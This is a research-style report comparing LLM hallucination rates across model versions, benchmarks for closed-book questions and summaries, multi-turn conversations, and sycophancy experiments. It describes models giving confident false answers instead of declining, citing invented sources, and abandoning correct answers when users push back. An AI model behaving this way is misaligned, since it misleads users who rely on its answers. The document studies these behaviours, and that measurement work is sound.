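| o1, o3 | PersonQA | +12 pp | +17 pp |
| o1, o3 | SimpleQA | +2 pp | +7 pp |
| o4-mini, GPT-5-mini | SimpleQA | −5 pp | −56 pp |
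| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | AA-Omniscience | +4 pp | Lower by at least 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 | Anthropic's four factual tests | Higher on at least three | Higher on three |
| Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | +1.8 pp | +1.8 pp |

Newer models do not reliably make fewer false statements. In these five pairs, the newer model made fewer in two and more in three. Accuracy is a poor predictor of whether false answers will rise or fall, since o3, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 all gained accuracy while giving more false answers, and GPT-5-mini lost accuracy while giving far fewer. Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, but someone upgrading from one version to the next cannot assume the new one will make fewer false statements, especially if it answers questions that the old one declined.

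All of these tests use difficult questions, most of which have short answers. A version that guesses more on obscure facts may still be more reliable on the everyday questions that most people ask, because it has learned more of the answers and so guesses less often.

### Does reasoning make models less truthful?

PersonQA cannot show that reasoning causes hallucinations, although the results for o3 and o4-mini prompted that idea. The model that did best, o1, is a reasoning model too. OpenAI trained all three to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. The presence of reasoning alone therefore does not explain why o3 was more willing to answer than o1.

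Comparing the same model with and without reasoning is a better test, and these comparisons suggest instead that reasoning reduces hallucinations. Turning reasoning on reduced them in the *HalluHard* tests, although more reasoning effort did not always reduce them further. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-5 hallucinates less than earlier models, especially when it reasons. Reasoning can help a model count letters or catch a contradiction, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

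The rewards used to train reasoning models are a more likely source of trouble. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning which rewards only correct answers can encourage guessing, for the same reason that accuracy-based tests do. It proposes asking the model for an answer together with a confidence and rewarding both. In its simplest form the reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. If it claims to be certain, it earns 1 point three times in ten and loses 1 point otherwise, an average of −0.4. If it states 30%, the average is 0.09, the highest it can reach with that answer.

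This reward formula does not favor deliberately wrong answers given with zero confidence, even though they would be perfectly calibrated. Such an answer scores zero, while an honest attempt with probability p of being right scores p² on average. The formula therefore encourages the model to answer even when it is unsure, and to tell the reader how unsure it is.

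## Question answering and summarisation

Most tests that compare model versions use closed-book questions, and a version that does better on them than another may still make as many errors when it summarises a document. A closed-book answer can be false because the model never learned the fact, learned a false version of it or failed to recall it. Errors in a summary come from the model distorting the supplied text or adding to it.

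*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about which university awarded David Hibbett a bachelor's degree. The answer is the University of Massachusetts Amherst. A model that replies "the University of Michigan" makes a typical closed-book error. The reply is specific and plausible, and a reader who does not know the answer has to look it up to find the mistake.

According to a news article in the test set of Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software, 2 to 3% of Americans have panic disorder and 18.1% have some kind of anxiety disorder. A summary that gives 18.1% as the share with panic disorder distorts the article, although the number and the illness both appear in it. The article's author also mentions taking medication, and a summary that says "antidepressants" adds a detail the article does not give. A reader can find both errors by comparing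 the summary with the article, without knowing anything about panic disorder.

### Facts a model has stored but cannot recall

In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Calderon and Yona (2026) examined whether models give wrong closed-book answers because they have not stored the relevant facts. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and prepared ten questions or other tasks about each. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in a passage resembling its training text, and as recalled if the model could also answer questions about it without the passage.

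GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without reasoning and 11–12% with reasoning. Models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often.

This test may overcount stored facts, since a passage can contain clues that help a model guess. But reasoning let reasoning models answer correctly for 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and for only 5–15% of those they had not stored, so the two groups seem to differ. Hard closed-book questions therefore test recall as well as knowledge. A related passage can help a model answer even if the passage does not contain the answer.

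### How testers choose closed-book questions

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions, in 38 categories such as health, law and politics, that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. They tested GPT-3 and other models of its time. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, while people were truthful on 94%. Haas and colleagues now consider the test saturated, meaning that current models score too well for it to distinguish between them.

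SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 short questions with one correct answer each. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. The paper does not establish whether a model that improves on short answers also improves on long ones.

TruthfulQA focuses on questions whose false answers are common in human-written text, while SimpleQA focuses on questions whose true answers are rare in it. Learning more from such text can therefore raise a model's score on SimpleQA while lowering it on TruthfulQA.

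Haas and colleagues, who work at Google, found wrong answers, ambiguous questions and many near-duplicates in SimpleQA. For example, 119 of the questions asked for the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They reduced the set to 1,000 questions and tracked the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro along the way:

| Step | Questions left | Score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
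| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3% |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4% |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0% |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accept a range of values for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Remove questions that three other models all answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6% |

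The score is F1, which combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, C/N, with the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly, C/(C+I):

F1 = 2C / (N + C + I)

For a model that attempts every question, F1 equals accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted about 99% of the final set.

In the last step, Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly, because correcting the answers had made the test easier and they wanted to leave room for improvement. This lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by almost 3 points, although neither the model nor the remaining questions had changed. When choosing among similar questions in earlier steps, the researchers had also favoured ones that all three models got wrong. That may be why GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original, while the average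 score across models hardly moved.

Google DeepMind also chose questions for difficulty in the closed-book part of its FACTS suite, FACTS Parametric, which takes its name from the parameters, or weights, that store a model's knowledge. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe four steps:

1. They collected questions that reflected the interests of many users, then picked the least common topics.
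2. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions with a search tool, and they kept those whose answers had support on Wikipedia.
3. Five open models answered without search, and they kept only the questions that all five got wrong.
4. Three people checked each remaining question and its answer.

This left 2,104 questions, one of which asks who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*.

Scores on such questions have risen quickly. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, at 55.3%, while o3 and GPT-5 scored about 51%. On FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues measured 63.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 76.4% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78.9% in March 2026, according to the newsletter writer Doroshenko.

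### Why hard questions do not measure everyday errors

When choosing questions for FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues removed every question that any of five open models had answered correctly, so each of those models would score close to zero on it. Such scores would understate how accurate the models are on factual questions in general. The selection also lowers other models' scores, though by less, because a question that five models got wrong will usually be hard for a sixth.

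The obscurity of a subject can affect how truthfully a model answers questions about it. Bang and colleagues divided Wikipedia pages into ten groups by how central each page is in the site's link network, a rough guide to how often its subject appears in training text. They used 500 pages from each group for their short questions. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet gave false answers more often on the most obscure subjects. Llama 3.1 405B had a fairly steady error rate on the questions it answered, but it declined to answer more of the obscure ones.

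The error rate in ordinary use therefore depends on how often people ask about obscure subjects, and a test chosen for difficulty says nothing about that. It can even rank two models in the wrong order. Here are two invented models:

| | Wrong on common questions | Wrong on obscure questions | Wrong overall, if 1 question in 20 is obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 60% | 4.0% |
| Model B | 3% | 50% | 5.4% |

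Model B does better than Model A on a test of obscure questions, but Model A gives fewer false answers to this group of users. A historian who asks mostly about minor figures would be better off with Model B.

### How Vectara tests summaries

Vectara has published a ranking of models by the faithfulness of their summaries since 2023. It tests each model in three steps:

1. The model receives an article and instructions to summarise it using only the information in it, in no more than 20% of its length. If it cannot do so, it may reply with a set sentence.
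2. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, compares the summary with the article and gives it a score from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
3. Vectara divides the number of failed summaries by the number of summaries the model wrote.

Vectara does not count refusals as errors, so it also reports how many articles each model summarised. It scores each summary as a whole, so the rate is not the share of claims that are false. Adding information from outside the article breaks the instructions, even if the information is true.

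Vectara first based its ranking on 1,000 articles. As models improved, the best ones' scores bunched together, and in late 2025 the company switched to more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Hallucination rates were much higher on the new set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Vectara changed the wording of its instructions at the same time, but the longer and harder articles more likely caused the increase.

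About half of the new articles are complex, such as a manual that explains which pins control how a device starts up. Models made more errors on these than on simple articles. Error rates also tended to rise with article length. This may be because a long article gives the model more details to confuse, or because the 20% limit allows a longer summary (100 words for a 500-word article, 2,000 for a 10,000-word one), with more claims that could be wrong. The trend is therefore weak evidence that models read long documents less accurately.

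### How FACTS tests answers based on a document

Google DeepMind (2025) launched the full FACTS suite in December 2025 with the data-science competition site Kaggle. The suite includes FACTS Parametric, a test with web search, a test with images, and FACTS Grounding, in which models work from a supplied document. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented the first version of FACTS Grounding. Cheng and colleagues kept its tasks and replaced the graders.

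People wrote the tasks, which include summarising a document, rewriting it and answering questions about it. The instructions tell the model to use only the document, which can be up to 32,000 tokens long. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 then grade each response, and the final score is the average of their results. A response passes only if it meets two conditions:

- The supplied text supports every claim that needs support.
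- The response adequately answers the user's request.

The second condition stops a model from scoring well by writing almost nothing. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and the model replies only that the company faced challenges, the reply fails because it gives no reasons, even though the document supports it. Vectara's method has no such check, so an equally vague summary would probably pass.

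### Whether the same models do well on both tasks

Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models on both FACTS Grounding and FACTS Parametric, nine of which are in the table. The last column is the share left after subtracting correct and declined answers, so it includes any replies the grader could not classify.

| Model | Passed with a document | Closed-book: correct | Closed-book: declined | Closed-book: false |
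|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 1.9% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.6% | 5.1% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.5% | 14.0% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.5% | 7.9% | 33.6% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.4% | 10.5% | 69.1% |

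The models' ranking with a document only weakly matches their closed-book ranking. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between scores with a document and closed-book accuracy is 0.28, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranking the models by how few false closed-book answers they gave, instead of by accuracy, raises the correlation to 0.43. With only 15 models, either correlation could easily be due to chance.

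Some models rank very differently when they are given a document. OpenAI's o3 fell from fourth on the closed-book questions to fourteenth with a document, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from ninth to second. GPT-5 mini answered few of the closed-book questions correctly but did better with a document than Grok 4, which got more than three times as many closed-book answers right. A small model's limited store of facts matters less if the document supplies them.

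Vectara's results show an even larger reversal. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate when summarising Vectara's new articles, but the lowest F1 of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested on SimpleQA Verified. It answered only 10% of those questions correctly and gave false answers to 74%. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest closed-book accuracy in the FACTS tests but was not in Vectara's top 25 for summaries.

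However, Gemini 3 Pro did well on FACTS Grounding, scoring within about 5 points of the best model, so its poor result on Vectara's ranking does not show that it handles documents badly in general. Vectara tests only summaries and does not check whether they are informative, while FACTS Grounding includes other tasks and fails evasive responses. Detailed responses therefore carry more risk of error on Vectara's test but are more likely to get credit on FACTS Grounding.

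The 2026 results for Gemini 3.1 Pro also suggest that memory and the use of supplied material can improve separately. Doroshenko reports an average of 67.7% over the four FACTS tests, with 85.6% for web search and 78.9% for closed-book questions. These figures imply an average of 53% on the other two tests, which use documents and images, compared with 58% for Gemini 3 Pro in the results of Cheng and colleagues. The comparison is uncertain because the scoring may have changed between the two reports. Doroshenko says Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first with 67.7%, but Cheng and colleagues had already given Gemini 3 Pro 68.8%.

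### What the difference between the tasks can show

Of the 15 models, 11 scored higher with a document than on the closed-book questions, and 4 scored lower. One of the 4, Gemini 3 Pro, failed 31% of the tasks with a document and 24% of the closed-book questions. This difference does not show that the model is more truthful without a document.

The tasks are scored in different units. A closed-book answer contains one fact, while a long response contains many claims and fails if any of them lacks support. If each response had 20 claims with independent errors, a failure rate of 31% would mean that about 1.8% of claims were unsupported. The true figure would be lower, because some responses fail for being uninformative. The closed-book questions were also chosen because models get them wrong, while the document tasks were not.

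Definitions of hallucination also differ. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* tests for both factual and "faithful" hallucinations, but counts formatting errors and omissions of requested content as faithful hallucinations. A summary with the wrong number of bullet points could therefore fail its test and pass Vectara's. Graders are also less accurate on summaries than on short answers, so the two rates are not equally reliable.

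Asking the same questions with and without access to text avoids most of these problems. Haas and colleagues report that models score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short, obscure facts, once they can use tools such as web search. The questions, answers and grading rules stay the same, so the improvement must come from the tools.

That result does not extend to long summaries, in which a model has to select and combine many facts. Tamber, Bao and colleagues observe in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models given a relevant text still frequently contradict it or add information it does not support. Models also make up answers when a long document does not contain the information asked for, and in conversation they can draw on both memory and supplied text in the same reply.

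### How instructions change the rate within a task

According to *SimpleQA Verified*, the research group Epoch AI's page on how it runs the test, models given only the question differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models to treat the test as a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

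Epoch AI reports only the share of correct answers. The new instruction makes that share a better measure of what models can recall, but the share does not indicate how many false answers a model gives when allowed to decline, as the experiment with GPT-5-mini showed. Epoch AI withdrew the old scores instead of mixing them with the new ones.

Asking for a short answer can also make a model less truthful. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 876 questions taken from satirical news and similar sources in English, French and Spanish. About half of the prompts asked for a brief answer, and the rest had neutral instructions or none. Three models graded the answers by majority vote, and an answer failed if it presented the satire as fact. When the prompt asked for brevity, 11 of the 17 models did significantly worse, by up to 20%.

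One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National wins the elections. No country had such a plan. A model with room to explain can point this out, but one limited to a few words tends to name a country. One model wrongly named Italy and described a confidential agreement between the Italian and French governments.

The remaining six models showed no significant change, but this does not show that short answers are safe with them, because a model that already accepted most of the false stories would have little room to get worse. The result is also weak evidence about questions with a sound premise, such as those in SimpleQA, where a correct answer may need only one or two words.

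The user's tone had a similar effect in another part of the same benchmark. Le Jeune and colleagues presented models with false or doubtful claims, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, in different wordings. Some prompts asked whether the claim could be true, and others stated it confidently or cited the user's teacher. When the user sounded confident, ten of the 17 models rejected the claims significantly less often, by up to 15%.

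All 17 models answered without a separate reasoning stage, so newer models may respond differently. Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, added reasoning models to the benchmark and concluded that reasoning does not guarantee better security. That conclusion covers bias, harmful content and attempts to bypass safeguards as well as hallucination.

Asking a model for brief replies could raise its error rate on questions and lower it on summaries. A short summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong, and a request for a summary seldom contains a false premise that the model has to correct. A tester who asked for brevity in both tasks might therefore mistake the effect of that instruction for a difference between the tasks.

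## Conversation and the build-up of errors over turns

In most question-answering and summarization tests, a model receives one request and writes one reply. A conversation has several turns, each made up of a user's message and the model's reply, and every reply is another chance for error. The model's earlier replies also become part of its input, so a false statement in the second turn can affect the reply in the fifth. Users may respond to a reply by asking for more detail, disputing a correct answer or asserting something false.

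### From single replies to whole dialogues

Luo and colleagues built *HalluDial* in 2024 from 4,094 dialogues in which people look for information on subjects such as music, food and animals. At each turn, the model received a passage of background text and the conversation so far, and wrote a reply of at most 80 words. A reply counted as a hallucination if it contradicted the passage or added something that neither the passage nor the conversation supported. For example, a reply that the Chicago area has one million employees would count as a hallucination if the figure in the passage was more than four million. The researchers graded the replies with HalluJudge, a version of Llama 2 7B that they had trained for this task.

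They reported the share of replies that contained a hallucination and the share of dialogues that contained at least one. The formula for independent errors in a long text, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, links the two, where p is the share of replies with a hallucination and n is the number of turns. The dialogues average 4.48 turns, and 2.77% of GPT-4o's replies contained a hallucination. The formula therefore gives 1 − 0.9723^4.48, or 11.8%, for the share of dialogues with at least one, almost exactly the observed rate.

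| Model | Replies with a hallucination | Dialogues with one, predicted | Dialogues with one, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.8% | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 3.1% | 13.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.8% | 15.9% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 snapshot | 8.9% | 34.0% | 32.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.9% | 40.3% | 37.0% |

All five observed rates are below the prediction. One likely reason is that the dialogues vary in length. If half of them had 2 turns and half had 7, the average would be about the same, but the prediction for Llama 2 7B would fall to 38%, because the extra turns often add errors to a dialogue that already has one. The same change would lower the prediction for GPT-4o by only about 0.2 percentage points.

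The other reason is that errors may cluster in the same dialogues. Every model replied to the same dialogues, so length cannot explain why GPT-3.5 fell 2.5 points short of its prediction while Mistral 7B, with a similar error rate, fell only 0.4 points short. In dialogues where GPT-3.5 made any errors, it made 1.26 on average, compared with the 1.07 expected if errors were independent. Its errors were probably concentrated in particular subjects or passages. They can't have spread from one reply to the next, because in this part of the test the history contained correct reference replies instead of the model's own.

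### When a model reads its own replies

Luo and colleagues then repeated the test with each model's own earlier replies in the history. Of the 21 models, 19 made slightly fewer errors per reply, one stayed the same and one got slightly worse. The rates should have risen if errors carried forward. Among the OpenAI models, the January 2024 snapshot of GPT-4 improved most, from 8.9% to 6.7%. Errors did not cluster more within dialogues either. GPT-3.5's average fell from 1.26 to 1.13 errors per affected dialogue.

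They offer two explanations. A model's own replies may help it avoid hallucinations when it also has a text to rely on, or the difference may arise because the conversation becomes less coherent when those replies fill the history. They do not explain why a less coherent conversation would contain fewer hallucinations. Perhaps the model relies more on the text when the conversation provides little useful context.

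All of these rates are probably much too low. While collecting training data for HalluJudge, the researchers had GPT-4 check replies from five models, and GPT-4 marked 24% as hallucinations. HalluJudge's rates for the same five models average 6% when the history contains reference replies. HalluJudge's published accuracy figures imply that it caught only about 18% of the hallucinations GPT-4 had marked in ordinary replies, although it caught nearly all of those GPT-4 had written on purpose. GPT-4 also makes grading mistakes, but if the 24% rate were right and hallucinations occurred independently, about 70% of dialogues would contain one.

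### How *HalluHard* checks a conversation

Fan and colleagues designed *HalluHard*, published in 2026, to be difficult for current models. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question describes a mechanic on trial for assault and asks whether a witness may testify that the mechanic had planned to be 1,000 miles away. After each of the model's first two replies, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question, for a total of three turns.

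The tested model receives no documents and must cite a source for each factual claim. Outside programming, a grading system checks the claims in four steps:

1. A language model extracts claims from the reply, together with the sources cited for them. The researchers sampled five claims per reply.
2. The system searches the web for each source, in up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
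3. It downloads the full text, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages.
4. A language model fails the claim unless the source exists as cited and supports the whole claim.

One reply stated that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the paper that introduced it. The paper exists, but it says that SimpleQA's answers must not change over time, so it contradicts the claim. A check that relies only on search snippets can miss errors like this. On about 120 claims about research papers, the system agreed with two human checkers' joint verdict 97% of the time on whether the source was right and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

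For programming, a grader judges each reply as a whole, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the reply. A reply fails if it contains any invented package, function or option, so the programming rates are shares of replies, while the other rates are shares of claims.

| Model | Average | Law | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
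| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 67.1% | 92.9% | 95.7% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 46.4% | 79.4% | 72.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

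Search helped most with research papers and medical guidelines. It made GPT-5.2 slightly worse on law and Claude Opus 4.5 slightly worse on programming.

The 84% rate counts a true claim as a failure if it has the wrong citation or if the cited source supports it only in part. On research papers, GPT-5.2 with reasoning cited a wrong or nonexistent source for 28% of its claims, and 74% of its claims lacked support in the source. Search cut the rate of wrong or nonexistent sources to 6%, but the rate of unsupported claims only to 52%. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar rate of wrong or nonexistent sources (7%) but fewer unsupported claims (30%). Part of this difference may come from the choice of sources, since Claude Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedia-like pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the model could not open.

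Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about obscure and invented artworks and papers. Models tended to decline to answer when the item was invented, but often gave false details about obscure items that exist. The researchers suggest that a model has some chance of guessing correctly about an obscure paper because its training data contains traces of that paper, but none of an invented one.

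### Why errors rise in some conversations and fall in others

Hallucination rates in *HalluHard* rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own mistakes, and they found some of the same wrong citations in later replies. On research papers, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 (20%) of its 166 wrong references from the first turn, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 (4%) of 256.

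Other causes could also explain those counts. A model could repeat a wrong reference because it learned the paper's details incorrectly, and would have made the same mistake in a new conversation. Follow-up questions may also cover finer details, including the obscure facts that the model gets wrong most often. To separate these causes, a tester could correct the first reply before asking the second question and see whether the rise in errors disappears.

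*PHRBench* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It gives models the same problems with either a truthful or a hallucinated statement added to the context. Accuracy was lower with the hallucinated statement than with the truthful one, falling from 61.6% to 44.7% for GPT-5.2 and from 57.5% to 48.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the gap may come from the truthful statements helping, but the results show that earlier context can change whether a model answers correctly. A model that makes more errors early on may therefore face a harder test later. In *TurnWise* (2026), replacing the earlier replies with a weaker model's changed the models' scores but usually not their ranking.

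In programming, error rates fell over the three turns. These conversations often begin with a broad request to build something, then narrow to fixing one function or finding out why a query is slow. Fan and colleagues suggest that a narrower problem leaves less room for invention. Even so, if 25.7% of Claude Opus 4.5's replies contain an invented package or function and the errors are independent across turns, 59% of three-turn conversations will contain at least one.

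Models' answers to real patients' questions also get worse after the first turn. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used patients' original questions and follow-ups, and had a model score each answer out of 100. GPT-5's average fell from 75 on the first turn to 64 on the second and 59 on the third, then levelled off. Claude Haiku started at 72 and lost 25 points by the third turn. All 238 dialogues had at least three turns, so the early drop is not due to easy conversations ending sooner. However, the score covers general quality as well as truth, and patients' follow-up questions may be harder than their first ones.

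*HalluDial* and *HalluHard* need not conflict. In *HalluDial*, the model receives a relevant passage at every turn, so it has a reliable text to use even if its last reply contained an error. In *HalluHard*, most models have only their memory and the conversation, which may already contain their mistakes. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the idea that turns do little harm when the facts are supplied. Open Gemma and Llama models misreported supplied information less often when the task was spread over several turns than when it came in a single prompt. The methods also differ, since *HalluDial* compares two kinds of history, while the rise in *HalluHard* comes from comparing early and late turns. In addition, a grader that misses most hallucinations could easily miss a small build-up.

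### Users who dispute a correct answer

Users can also introduce errors, because models tend to give way to them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4–11% of their answers when the user only asked "Are you sure?", and 15–34% when the user asserted something false. False assertions turned correct answers into wrong ones in 13–27.5% of cases, depending on the model (18% for o3).

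Random sampling might have produced some of those changes even without the user's doubt. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, correct for this by replaying each conversation without the user's objection and subtracting how often the answer still changes. In one set of conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 26% of its answers with no objection.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, followed what happens after a model gives way. They used 1,500 factual questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly in two different wordings, which was between 1.5% and 21% of them. The user then argued for a particular false answer over four turns by contradicting the model, asserting the answer confidently, insisting on it and appealing to an authority. As soon as the model accepted the false answer, the researchers saved the conversation and asked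 the question again, both there and in a new conversation. The temperature was zero throughout. These are the results for five of the eight small open models:

| Model | Accepted the false answer | Correct when asked again in the same conversation | Correct in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 90% | 54% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% | 8% | 89% |
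| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 93% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3 8B | 52% | 83% | 91% |

The last two columns are percentages of the cases in which the model had accepted the false answer. Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B gave way about equally often, but Llama nearly always failed to return to the truth in the same conversation, while the DeepSeek model always did. (At least three of the DeepSeek model's eight failures in new conversations were correct answers that the grader rejected because they came in full sentences.)

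The question was worded differently in those two columns, so Dutta and colleagues ran a stricter comparison that changed only the conversation history. On 46 questions where it had given way, Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 correctly with the full history and 42 when a neutral exchange replaced it. Its weights were the same in both cases, so the model could still produce the true answer, but the conversation prevented it. The Qwen and DeepSeek models showed no significant difference. In a related test, six larger open models, including GPT-OSS 120B, gave way 87 times and answered correctly in 79 of those cases when asked again in the same conversation.

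### How much depends on the wording

Small changes in the wording of a user's objection can greatly change how often it persuades a model. Dutta and colleagues compared their standard one-message objection with 12 other versions. On average, the other versions persuaded the models less often, by 13 percentage points for Qwen 3.5 4B, 22 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 29 points for the 8B DeepSeek model. For Qwen 3.5 4B, individual versions ranged from 22 points below the standard to 8 points above it. A difference of 10 points between two studies could therefore come from the wording alone.

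Spreading the objections over several turns can also make them more persuasive than putting them all in the last message. This raised false acceptance by 27 points for Qwen 3.5 4B but made no significant difference for Llama 3.2 3B or the 8B DeepSeek model. However, *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that accept images and found that plain statements, the most effective kind of pressure, produced sycophantic answers less often over several turns (52%) than in a single turn (58%). Appeals to authority produced them in 45% of single-turn cases.

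Huang and Zhang tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and found that a model that resists one kind of objection may yield to another. Most of their results come from 240 moral questions, which have no agreed true answer, so the results measure how easily a model changes its verdict. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than with no objection. A mild challenge that stated no opinion added only 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the challenge added 22. Across ten models, the rankings under the two kinds of objection were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01.

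The opposing opinion also had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where a model's repeated answers were split than on questions where it always gave the same answer. Claude Opus 5's answers did not shift in either case. If the same is true of factual questions, a test made up of facts that a model consistently gets right will understate how often users' disagreement leads it to abandon correct answers about obscure facts.

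### Telling true corrections from false ones

A model that never changed its answer would resist every false claim, but it would also ignore users who are right. Huang and Zhang point out that a single rate of changed answers doesn't distinguish between correcting a wrong answer and abandoning a correct one. On arithmetic problems, one of their models worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new working.

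Several experiments suggest that models often follow a suggestion whether or not it is true. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on medical questions, presenting the possible answers over successive turns instead of all at once. Models that had first declined to answer switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50%. Dutta and colleagues found that after their small models had accepted a false answer, a true correction with no evidence worked in 108 of 115 cases. But when the user made a false claim and supplied a verified passage that contradicted it, the models gave the correct answer in only 24 of 115 cases, so they seem to have followed the user's claim rather than the evidence.

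Starting a new conversation removes true claims along with false ones. Dutta and colleagues tried a rule that applied whenever a model reversed its answer. The software resubmitted the question in two wordings, without the earlier conversation, and kept the answer only if both replies agreed. The rule reduced lasting false answers from 2 in 200 to none, but on a separate set of 200 questions where the user's correction was right, it reduced correct final answers from 163 to zero.

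## How large the three effects are and how they interact

In the experiments by Dutta and colleagues, accepting a false answer did lasting harm to Llama 3.2 3B's later replies but far less harm to those of the Qwen and DeepSeek models. This is an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. If version, temperature and task interact, testers can't simply measure each effect separately and add them up, and a result for one task or temperature may not hold for another.

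### Percentage points and ratios

Whether two factors interact can depend on how a tester measures the change. In this invented example, a new version halves the rate of false statements on two tasks:

| Task | Old version | New version | Change | New rate divided by old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | 40% | 20% | −20 pp | 0.5 |
| Summaries | 4% | 2% | −2 pp | 0.5 |

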